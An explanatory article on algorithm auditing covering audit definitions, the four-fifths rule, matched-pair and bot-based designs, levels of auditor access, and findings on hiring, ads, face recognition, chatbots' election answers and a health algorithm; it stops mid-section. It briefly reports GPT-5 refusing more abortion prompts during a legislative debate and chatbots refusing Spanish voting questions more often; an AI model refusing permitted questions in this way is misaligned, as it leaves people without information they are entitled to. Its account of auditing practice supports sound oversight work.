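# Algorithm auditing: what audits find, what they miss and how far they make anyone accountable

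## What an algorithm audit is

An algorithm audit is an independent assessment of a particular automated system, meant to hold the people responsible for it to account for how it behaves. Such systems rank job applicants, score defendants, match faces to photographs or choose what a social media user sees next. The auditors may be journalists, university researchers, campaign groups, regulators, consultancies or staff of the companies that make the systems. Finance, food safety and health care have relied on audits for much longer, and algorithm auditing adopted the term before it had comparable rules on who may audit and how. A survey of the field, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), listed 438 people in 189 organisations whose work was related to algorithm auditing. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point".

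Suppose a software vendor sells an employer a tool that screens job applicants. The vendor has fitted a statistical model to records of past hires, and the model scores each applicant from a form and a résumé. The employer interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off it chooses. Suppose also that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 50 of the men and 40 of the women get interviews. An auditor tries to answer questions such as whether that gap is large enough to matter, whether the tool causes it, and who ought to do something about it. The auditee is the organisation whose system the auditor examines, which here could be the vendor, the employer or both.

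### The parts of the definition

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 on audits. To decide which papers to include, they defined an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with the aim of accountability, whether or not the auditor states that aim.

Independence means that the assessors are operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system, though they may work for the same company. The vendor's compliance staff could audit the screening tool, provided that they are separate enough from its developers or follow a process separate from development. This is a weak standard, and many disputes over particular audits are about whether it is strict enough.

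An audit has to target a specific system, such as one vendor's hiring tool rather than hiring software in general. Birhane and colleagues excluded studies of models that researchers had trained themselves to illustrate a point. They accepted stand-ins when the real product was inaccessible. For example, one audit of the exam-monitoring company Proctorio examined OpenCV, the open-source software underlying the commercial product. Such a stand-in is reasonable evidence, though the company may have made its own changes on top of it.

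Expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as specific as a numerical threshold. Without an expectation to compare it with, "40 of 100 women advanced" describes a result but is not enough to judge whether the system passed or failed.

The definition's requirement that an audit aim at accountability excludes most academic work on fairness. Accountability here means, roughly, having to answer to someone who can impose consequences. A paper that compares fairness formulas in the abstract is not an audit, because nobody intends to use it to judge an existing system. An audit meets the definition if it aims at accountability, even if it doesn't achieve it. Birhane and colleagues found that only a subset of audits lead to the outcomes their authors wanted.

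### Who audits whom

The usual labels for audits depend on the auditor's contractual relationship with the auditee. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, the organisation hires a contractor to examine it. In a third-party audit, an outsider who has no contract with the organisation examines it.

First-party auditors can usually see the most and are best placed to get a fault fixed, but the public rarely hears what they found. *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites Amazon as an exception. In 2018 it became known that the company had abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Whether that review was an audit, as Birhane and colleagues define it, depends on how separate the reviewers were from the developers.

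Second-party audits have caused the most trouble over what audits are called. The researchers Wilson and Mislove worked under contract for pymetrics, which sells applicant screening. They inspected its code and tested the software on deliberately biased data. They published the results with pymetrics employees, and the company promoted the study as a "third-party audit". Members of the research community that had hosted the paper objected in an open letter that pymetrics had paid for the work and co-written it. HireVue, another screening company, hired the consultancy ORCAA, which read its documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the firm. Critics said that HireVue misrepresented the findings and let people read the report only under a non-disclosure agreement. In both disputes, the critics attacked how the company used an audit it had bought, and neither dispute shows that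 the auditors did their work badly.

Third-party auditors have no client to please, but they often have little access to the systems they audit. The news organisation ProPublica, for instance, analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending and reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white defendants.

The words "internal" and "external" are less reliable guides, because the same contractor can be internal in one paper and external in another. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract internal, including a hired firm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) uses "external" for a firm that the auditee pays, as long as strict safeguards prevent conflicts of interest.

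### The model and the deployed system

In the screening example, the model only produces a score. Whether a woman gets an interview also depends on the cut-off, the questions in the form, and whether recruiters follow the ranking. The deployed system is the model together with the data, people, settings and procedures through which it affects anyone. An auditor who tests only the model may learn little about the deployed system.

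*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts a dispute over face recognition that arose from this difference. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had misused the product, because the company recommended accepting only matches with a confidence of 99% for public safety work. The ACLU had used 80%, which it said was the default setting. Amazon was defending the model at its recommended setting, while the ACLU had tested the product as a police department would first receive it. The ACLU's choice looks better for accountability, since police forces are known to depart from good practice with these tools, even running sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes through them. But the ACLU had not watched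 any police force at work, so its test relied on a plausible guess about how the police would use the product.

People can also undo what a model does. Vecchione and colleagues cite research by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges follow risk-scoring software's recommendations inconsistently, which may bring back biases that the software had kept out. A hiring manager given a balanced shortlist could also bring back bias at the interview.

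### Benchmarks, red teams, impact assessments and certificates

Several related practices share methods with audits, and the boundaries are not sharp. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which anyone can score any model. Its scores are comparable, but it is usually not designed for a particular deployment, and nobody in particular has to answer for a low score. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes one type of audit as an extension of benchmarking, in which the auditor checks whether a system still works as intended after deployment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does work that falls between the two. It uses standard tests to benchmark the accuracy of face recognition algorithms that vendors submit, but it publishes the results under the vendors' names, so buyers and legislators can act on them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* counts it among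 third-party auditors.

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and try to make a system fail. One success proves that a failure is possible but does not show how common it is. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists red-teaming and standardised audit protocols as separate lines of work. Twitter's 2021 "bias bounty" falls somewhere between the two. Users had noticed bias in how the site cropped photographs, so the company released the cropping code and offered cash prizes to anyone who could demonstrate harm. Outsiders tested a real product, but Twitter set the terms, and the contestants looked for whatever faults they could find, with no common threshold for an acceptable result.

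An impact assessment produces an open list of the risks a system might pose to people. Lam and colleagues argue that an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. This requirement would exclude some studies that Birhane and colleagues count as audits. In one, researchers held workshops with front-line workers and families to learn how child welfare algorithms affected them. Birhane and colleagues class it as an "ecosystem" audit, meaning one that examines the communities and settings around a system.

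A certificate is a statement that a system or an organisation meets a standard. It may rest on an audit, or only on paperwork that nobody independent has checked. An audit may also end in a damning report and no certificate. The European Union's AI Act requires "conformity assessments" of some systems, and Lam and colleagues cite an argument by Mökander and others that these are in effect audits. The argument is plausible when an outside body does the assessing, but an assessment lacks independence when developers sign off their own work.

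### Assurance and detection

Some of this disagreement arises because the word "audit" draws on two older traditions. In financial auditing, an accountant checks a company's statements against accepted standards to give investors and lenders assurance that they can rely on those statements. Lam and colleagues, most of whom have worked at the audit firm BABL AI, model their framework on this practice, with public criteria, trained auditors and published results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise defines an audit by the assurance it provides, and adds an "assurance level", which is the confidence a reader can reasonably place in the conclusions given the auditor's scope, access and methods.

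The other tradition is the social science field experiment on discrimination. American civic groups and researchers began working together to document discrimination in the 1940s and 1950s. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large studies in which people of different races, matched in other respects, went looking for homes and recorded how sellers and landlords treated them. According to Vecchione and colleagues, these audits were meant to expose discrimination and help end it.

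An employer that pays for an audit of its screening tool probably wants assurance it can show applicants and regulators, while a rejected applicant wants detection. The two sides also disagree about what counts as an audit. Lam and colleagues hold that outside investigations without adequate access to the system are valuable but do not conventionally count as audits. That would exclude much of the journalism that made algorithm audits famous. A review of the research, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), requires an audit to have independent auditors, adhere to an established standard or certification, and evaluate the whole system. Fewer than 5% of the studies it covers refer to such a standard, and it concludes that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing. Much of it could still qualify under the looser definition of Birhane and colleagues. *Toward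 Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers the word "assurance" because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

For hiring tools, both traditions tend to begin with the same arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who receive the favourable outcome, divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In the example:

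- men's selection rate: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5
- women's selection rate: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4
- women's impact ratio: 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

The four-fifths rule compares the last figure with 0.8. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that works against a race, sex or ethnic group. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Compared with the white rate, the Hispanic group passes with a ratio of 0.8, but the American Indian group fails with 0.75. The women in the earlier example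 also pass with exactly 0.8, though their ratio would have been 0.78 if 39 of them had advanced instead of 40.

Little should depend on one applicant, and the agencies did not intend it to. Their 1979 document describes the rule as a practical way to keep enforcers' attention on serious discrepancies and says it is "not intended as a legal definition". The regulation (EEOC, 2024) allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged applicants from one group. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made the applicant pool unusual. The ratio does not account for sample size. With 100 men and 100 women, a tool that treated both groups alike would still produce a gap of ten points or more by chance about 15%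 of the time. With 10,000 of each, it would almost never do so, yet the impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases.

The legal test also has more steps than the rule, so a tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 may be lawful and one with a ratio of 0.9 may be unlawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out how a claim over unequal effects proceeds under the statute. The person complaining must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that it refuses an equally effective alternative that would do less harm. An impact ratio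 is only part of the evidence needed for the first step, because a low ratio does not establish what caused it.

The same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional, on the ground that they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent and so push them towards decisions based on race. It acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its own hiring regulations, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The commission's agenda, according to the National Law Review, projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The statute remains in force. Private claims and claims under state law also remain, as the National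 Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, auditors can still calculate impact ratios, but an auditor who holds a tool to 0.8 will need another reason for choosing that number.

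## How audits are designed and what each design can show

Researchers can test whether employers treat applicants differently because of race by sending employers pairs of applications that are alike except for a detail that signals race. Many software audits adapt this design, which is called a matched-pair test. In the résumé version described in *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), researchers write two equivalent résumés, put a name such as Emily on one and Lakisha on the other, and count the replies from real employers. They assign the names at random so that a small difference in quality between the résumés cannot consistently favour either name.

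### What a matched pair identifies

Suppose an auditor sends one pair to each of 400 vacancies, with these results:

- both applicants get an interview: 40 vacancies
- only Emily gets an interview: 40
- only Lakisha gets an interview: 20
- neither gets an interview: 300

Emily's rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%, and Lakisha's is 60 out of 400, or 15%. The whole difference comes from the 60 vacancies where employers treated the two applicants differently, with 40 favouring Emily and 20 favouring Lakisha. If the name had no effect, each of those 60 employers would be equally likely to favour either applicant, and a split at least this lopsided would occur only a little over 1% of the time. Because the résumés were otherwise equivalent, the auditor can attribute the gap to the name, but can't tell exactly what employers read into the name, which may suggest social class or age as well as race.

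A matched-pair test also leaves out real applicants, who differ in more than their names. Suppose a screening tool ignores names but marks people down for career breaks. It advances 50% of applicants without a break and 10% of those with one. If 40% of the women who apply have had a break, and 10% of the men, the tool advances 34% of women and 46% of men, an impact ratio of 0.74. A matched-pair test that changed only the name would find no difference. Both results are correct, because the matched-pair test checks whether the tool responds to a signal of sex, while the impact ratio compares how often it advances the women and men who actually apply.

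Résumé tests usually end at the invitation to interview because the applicants are fictitious. The housing audits of the 1970s went further by sending people in person, and researchers have used the same approach for mortgages and car sales. But two people never differ only in the trait being tested. The testers also know what the study is about, and Sandvig and colleagues note a long-standing worry that researchers who expect discrimination may subtly produce it.

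All these tests rely on deception and take up the time of employers or landlords who may have done nothing wrong. Researchers generally accept this when the question is important enough. Sandvig and colleagues contrast such tests with a 2001 study of customer service, in which a Columbia University professor wrote to New York restaurants with a false story of food poisoning and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

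Software changes the method in two ways. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one company's system, and the company may resist. Tests are also easier to repeat, because an auditor can put thousands of invented applicants through a model in an afternoon. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that testing a firm's human recruiters would mean asking all of them to rate sets of applications, and that recruiters who knew about the test could hide their preferences.

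### Five designs for auditing a platform

Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to audit an online platform. The most direct is a code audit, in which researchers read the algorithm. They cite the precedent of SABRE, the American Airlines reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Employees had tuned its display to put American's own flights first, and in 1984 US regulators required operators of such systems to tell anyone who asked what criteria they used to rank flights and how much weight each carried. Reading code can show whether its designers wrote in a particular rule. Finding no suspicious rule doesn't show that a system is harmless, because discriminatory software rarely contains a line that mentions race and its effects depend on the data it processes. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about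 what that part did, and some resorted to running data through it to find out. Publishing code can also help people game the system, so Reddit kept secret a component that protects its voting from spam.

In a user survey, researchers ask people what a platform shows them, or collect their searches and results with their permission. This can describe what users encounter in ordinary life better than any other design. The typical error is to infer a cause from a difference between users. If poorer users get worse search results, the platform may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things. People also misremember. In some survey research, comparisons with measured behaviour have found error rates as high as 50%. Screenshots and browser plug-ins reduce that error, but people may still refuse to share anything about their health or money.

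In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform many requests and records what comes back. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 film categories on Netflix, including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". Scraping can show what a platform contains or how it responds to a given request. The results may differ from what people see, because the script may use a developers' interface or send requests that no customer would make. By 2014, one member of Sandvig's team had received legal advice that scraping almost certainly broke the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court read that law more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

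Automated fake accounts, or "sock puppets", are the closest equivalent to matched pairs. Researchers program accounts that differ in one respect, such as stated age or viewing history, and compare what the platform shows each one. This can show that the difference changes the output, and it works for subjects that volunteers would rather not discuss, such as HIV status. But a scripted account may not behave like any real person, for example if it always clicks the first result. Enough fake activity could also change the system being studied, though Sandvig and colleagues thought this manageable on a large platform.

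They preferred a fifth design, which replaces the scripts with recruited people. Paid or volunteer testers carry out set tasks, such as running the same search from many countries, and send in the results. Human testers are less likely than scripts to break rules against automated access. The researchers still choose the task, so the results do not show how often people would do it unprompted. If testers use their own accounts, their results may also differ for reasons the researchers did not mean to test.

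### Fake accounts and real viewers on YouTube

Research on YouTube shows that findings can depend heavily on whether researchers use scripted accounts or study real viewers. Critics suspected that the site's recommendations drew viewers towards extreme politics. Audits with scripted accounts found that blindly accepting the recommendations led to ideologically slanted videos, which suggested that the algorithm was at least partly to blame. Studies of real viewers over many months suggested otherwise, because on average their consumption of radical videos did not rise over time and closely matched what they consumed elsewhere on the web.

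*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) argues that neither kind of study could settle the question. Records of real viewers show what people clicked on but not what YouTube offered them. Studies using rule-following accounts didn't compare the results with what the same viewer would otherwise have watched. Suppose researchers score videos for partisanship, with zero as neutral, and an account with a far-right history follows the recommendations and watches videos averaging 0.10. If the person whose history the account copied went on to watch videos averaging 0.15, the recommendations were less partisan than that person's own choices. Without that comparison, an auditor might report that the algorithm has a slant of 0.10.

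The same mistake is possible in online shopping. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Analysts who counted such clicks had credited recommendations with roughly 10–30% of site activity and revenue, but some of those shoppers would have searched for the product anyway.

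Hosseinmardi and colleagues supplied the missing comparison by giving their bots the histories of real people. They chose 125 viewers from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, which ran from October 2021 to December 2022: 32 who watched mostly centrist news and 93 whose news viewing was mostly far-right. For each viewer, four logged-in bots first watched the same 60 videos in the same order as the person had, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations for 60 videos. Of those three, one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 there, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. With repetitions, the experiment produced 1,304 viewing paths.

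The researchers subtracted the partisanship of each recommended path from that of the person's own path. The baseline difference was positive for all three rules, ranging from 0.016 for random sidebar choices to 0.047 for the homepage, so people's own viewing was more partisan than what YouTube would have picked for them. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It did not change noticeably as the paths grew longer, although it would have if recommendations steadily pulled people towards extremes. In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

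This is good evidence that, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, simply following its recommendations did not push such viewers towards more partisan videos, but it is weaker evidence that the recommender had no part in forming their tastes. The people in the panel chose videos with YouTube's recommendations on the screen, so replaying their choices with a bot does not show what they would have watched on a site without a recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the difference between the two paths the viewer's "preference", but earlier recommendations may have shaped some of that preference.

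### Three kinds of access

The YouTube bots had black-box access, which means they could only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's code, parameters or internal workings. Contextual access covers the surroundings, such as training data, documents, logs, staff and the outcomes of real decisions. With black-box access, an auditor could submit invented résumés with and without a career break and discover that the screening tool marks applicants down for breaks. With white-box access, the auditor might find the penalty in the formula, if the model is simple enough to read. Only contextual access would show whether recruiters followed the scores and who got the job.

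The right kind of audit depends on the question. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives examples of what a regulator might want to know about a platform. One is whether it recommends harmful material to children, which an auditor could test from outside by using fake accounts that give a child's age. Another is whether its measures against illegal content work as the company claims, which the regulator would probably need the company's own records to check.

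Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. It provides evidence about the particular model the company uses, whereas training data or a description of the training method does not, because the same data and method can produce models that behave differently. They compare it to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. Black-box access also exposes fewer trade secrets and lets auditors try situations that have not yet arisen and reuse a test when the developer redesigns the model.

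Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this minimum is too low for a serious assessment. An auditor who can only send inputs has to guess which ones will cause trouble. With access to the model's parameters, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. The auditor can also study the model's internal activity, or train it a little further to see whether harmful behaviour the developer suppressed comes back. Documents and the developer's test results help the auditor decide where to look. Without such access, auditors may miss serious failures and have little idea how to correct the ones they find.

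Cen and Alur describe a case that supports this. Around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave reactions, such as the angry-face emoji, five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic or low-quality news. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. Outsiders might have noticed that angry posts did well, but they would have had trouble working out the weight from the posts alone. Someone reviewing the ranking formula could have questioned the weight at once. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

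The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since access can be necessary but not sufficient. If an outside test finds that a system gives harmful answers, that finding holds however limited the auditor's access was. Limited access matters more when the test finds nothing wrong, because fuller access might have revealed a problem.

The strength of outside tests is that they don't need the company's consent. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue from two decades of social media research that scholars can't depend on companies for data, because companies have changed the rules for access and have reason to fear what researchers will publish. A company also can't easily prepare special answers for testers if it doesn't know who they are.

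Outsiders can also test continually. Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project asks language models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, the project recorded a rise in how often OpenAI's GPT-5 refused prompts about abortion. Refusals returned to their usual level a week later. The timing does not prove that the debate caused the change, but a single audit a month earlier or later would have missed it.

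### Seven chatbots and the rules for voting

Even a well-designed outside test can examine the wrong thing. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of what AI products told voters. The firm Dewey Digital took popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and entered them word for word into seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about voting and about the candidates in 63 close races.

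Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The products gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

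Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface. NPR reported both statements in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026).

The objection is plausible in principle. A developer interface lets programmers send text to a model from their own software, while a chatbot on a website surrounds the model with other components. Metaxa and Engler list several that can change an answer, including input and output filters, standing instructions from the company, web search tools, and a memory of the user's earlier conversations. A test that bypasses these components measures the model but not the whole system a voter would use. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed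 to match a system's behaviour in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the system in the form people use, and their own paper lists securing evidence that reflects deployed behaviour as an unsolved problem.

An earlier test had led to a similar argument. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reported on election questions that experts had put to five leading AI models through developer interfaces. The experts rated half the answers inaccurate, according to the Las Vegas Sun, which acknowledged that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Meta's Llama 2 had described a nonexistent "Vote by Text" service for Californians. Meta said that Llama 2 was "a model for developers" rather than something the public would consult. But websites such as Poe and Perplexity Labs were offering it to the public at the time,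 so for their users a product built on the developer interface was the deployed system.

The nonprofit's 2026 reply therefore takes the right approach by comparing the two interfaces instead of assuming that they match. How much it settles depends on how many questions the comparison covered and how closely the answers agreed. Even on the website, a person with months of saved conversations may get a different answer than someone with a new account does. It is fair to treat the one-in-three figure as a serious warning about Claude's voting answers, but not as the exact error rate that voters encountered.

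An audit's results depend as much on its questions and its definition of an error as on the interface it tests. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a chatbot test by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), gives a failure rate of 29% for general questions in English, about double Gardner's figure. More than half of those failures were incomplete or unclear answers. Only 12% of all answers were outdated or inaccurate, close to Gardner's 13.9%. The similarity may be partly coincidence, since ISD chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute.

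### An audit as a hypothesis test

To reach a verdict from such figures, Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to reject a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis. They compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, such as the presumption of innocence, because whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof.

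A system *f* complies with a rule if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0, where *g*(*f*) measures how far the system exceeds what the rule allows. If a rule allows men's selection rate to exceed women's by at most 5 percentage points, *g*(*f*) is the true gap minus 5 points. An auditor who presumes compliance takes *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 as the null hypothesis and rejects it only on strong evidence. If the auditor presumes non-compliance instead, the null hypothesis is *g*(*f*) > 0, and the company has to supply the evidence that overturns it.

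The choice of presumption can decide the result. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced, a gap of 10 points. With so few applicants, chance alone typically moves the observed gap by about 7 points. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the presumption would need an observed gap of about 16.5 points to overturn a presumption of compliance. To overturn a presumption of non-compliance, the auditor would need women to do better than men by about 6.5 points. The 10-point gap overturns neither presumption, so the tool passes under the first and fails under the second.

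Before reaching a verdict, the auditor also has to choose the evidence, such as records of past applicants or answers to test inputs, and the tolerance, meaning the acceptable risk of a false alarm. The auditor must also specify what Cen and Alur call the model, a set of assumptions about how the evidence came about, including which people or questions the system will face. The voting test, for example, assumed that popular Google searches resemble what voters ask chatbots. If people ask chatbots longer or more personal questions, the error rate could be higher or lower than the test found.

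The presumption also affects how companies behave. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit every year. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not name a null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that if auditors presume compliance, an employer has a reason to hand over as little data as possible, because a small sample is unlikely to overturn the presumption. Under that presumption, an audit of a compliant tool may also never produce the significant result that the rules seem to require, because statistical significance can justify rejecting a null hypothesis but not accepting it. Presuming non-compliance avoids this problem and gives employers a reason to provide more data, but honest employers with few applicants may then be unable to prove that a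 fair tool is fair.

Hypothesis tests work best when the auditor decides on one question in advance, but real audits usually involve many. If an auditor runs ten independent checks on a fully compliant system, and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Statistical corrections exist, but they are harder to apply when nobody knows how many audits will follow or when the results of one audit determine what the next will test. Rejecting the null hypothesis also indicates only that the system breaks a rule, so the company still has to find the part that needs changing.

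## What audits have found

Early audits looked for four main kinds of problem in automated systems. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened more than 500 papers, kept 62 that tested systems in commercial or public use, and sorted them by the problem they mainly addressed:

- discrimination (21 studies): the system treats or affects people differently according to race, sex, age, income or a similar characteristic
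- distortion (29): the system presents media in a way that misrepresents or hides an underlying reality
- exploitation (5): the system makes inappropriate use of other people's content or of sensitive personal information
- misjudgement (7): the system gets a prediction or classification wrong

Bandy gave each study one label, although a misjudgement can also be discriminatory. A second person labelled 12 of the studies and agreed only moderately with Bandy. After the two revised the definitions, they agreed on all 12 studies in a second set.

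Bandy's review is now mainly of historical interest because its studies date from 2012 to 2020, before chatbots were in wide public use, and only two tested software that processes language. Birhane and colleagues later collected more than five times as many papers, including studies of how people experience a system, which Bandy left out. The number of studies on each kind of system partly reflects what researchers chose to study, so search engines' share of Bandy's studies (25 of 62) does not measure their share of the harm.

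### Who sees an advertisement

Some systems discriminate in how they portray a group, whoever is using them. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names and found that ads suggesting an arrest record tended to appear with names associated with Black people, as Bandy recounts. Google replied that its advertising system did no racial profiling. Sweeney could not tell from the searches who was responsible, because an advertiser can submit several versions of an ad and Google's software learns which ones people click on most.

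Other audits examine who sees advertised opportunities. On Facebook, an advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, and the platform decides which members of that audience see the ad. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an ad for careers in science and engineering whose settings favoured neither sex, and found that it reached fewer women than men. They traced the gap to price. Other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so software that buys views as cheaply as possible buys more views from men, even if nobody intends that result.

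The content of an ad can also skew its audience. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook job ads with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Such skews could reflect predictions about who is interested or qualified. To test the role of qualifications, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) paired ads for jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women, such as delivering pizzas for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Facebook still showed the two ads to different proportions of men and women. Qualifications therefore can't explain the skew, though differences in users' interests might. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

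Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed in a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department to change how it delivers housing ads. The settlement did not cover education ads, which Imana and colleagues audited in 2024. They found that Meta showed for-profit colleges' ads to a larger share of Black users than comparable public universities' ads.

### Faces and voices

The best-known audit of face analysis is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by sex and skin type. Face++, a Chinese product, was right about 90% of the time overall. But Bandy reports error rates of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with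 darker skin, would have shown a smaller gap.

Bandy attributes such gaps largely to training data with too few darker-skinned women. That is plausible, since Buolamwini and Gebru found the same shortage in public face datasets that researchers used as benchmarks. But they had only black-box access to the three products, so they could not inspect the training data. A follow-up audit found similar gaps in products from Amazon and Kairos. By then, the companies named in 2018 had released more accurate versions. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering to infer sex from faces.

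Current concern is mostly about face matching, where software compares a photograph with a database to identify someone. In December 2025 the UK Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of software that police used to search their national database. With a low threshold for declaring a match, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly produced a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, including 9.9% for Black women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests. Police were therefore still using software with large gaps between groups seven years after *Gender Shades*, although better software was available. The two audits measured different tasks, so their error rates do not show a trend.

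*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports tests of nine AI models that accept speech, varying the language, the speaker's accent and gender, and the order of the answer options. The models were relatively robust to demographic differences but highly sensitive to the language and to the order of the options. This offers some reassurance about how well models understand different speakers when the questions have fixed answers. However, a model that passes this test could still mark some accents down when scoring a job interview or an oral exam, where it has to judge the speaker.

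### A health algorithm that predicted cost

In the cases above, outsiders could measure a gap but had limited means of explaining it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had much better access for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), which examined a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

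The product used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital treated high predicted cost as a sign of high need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

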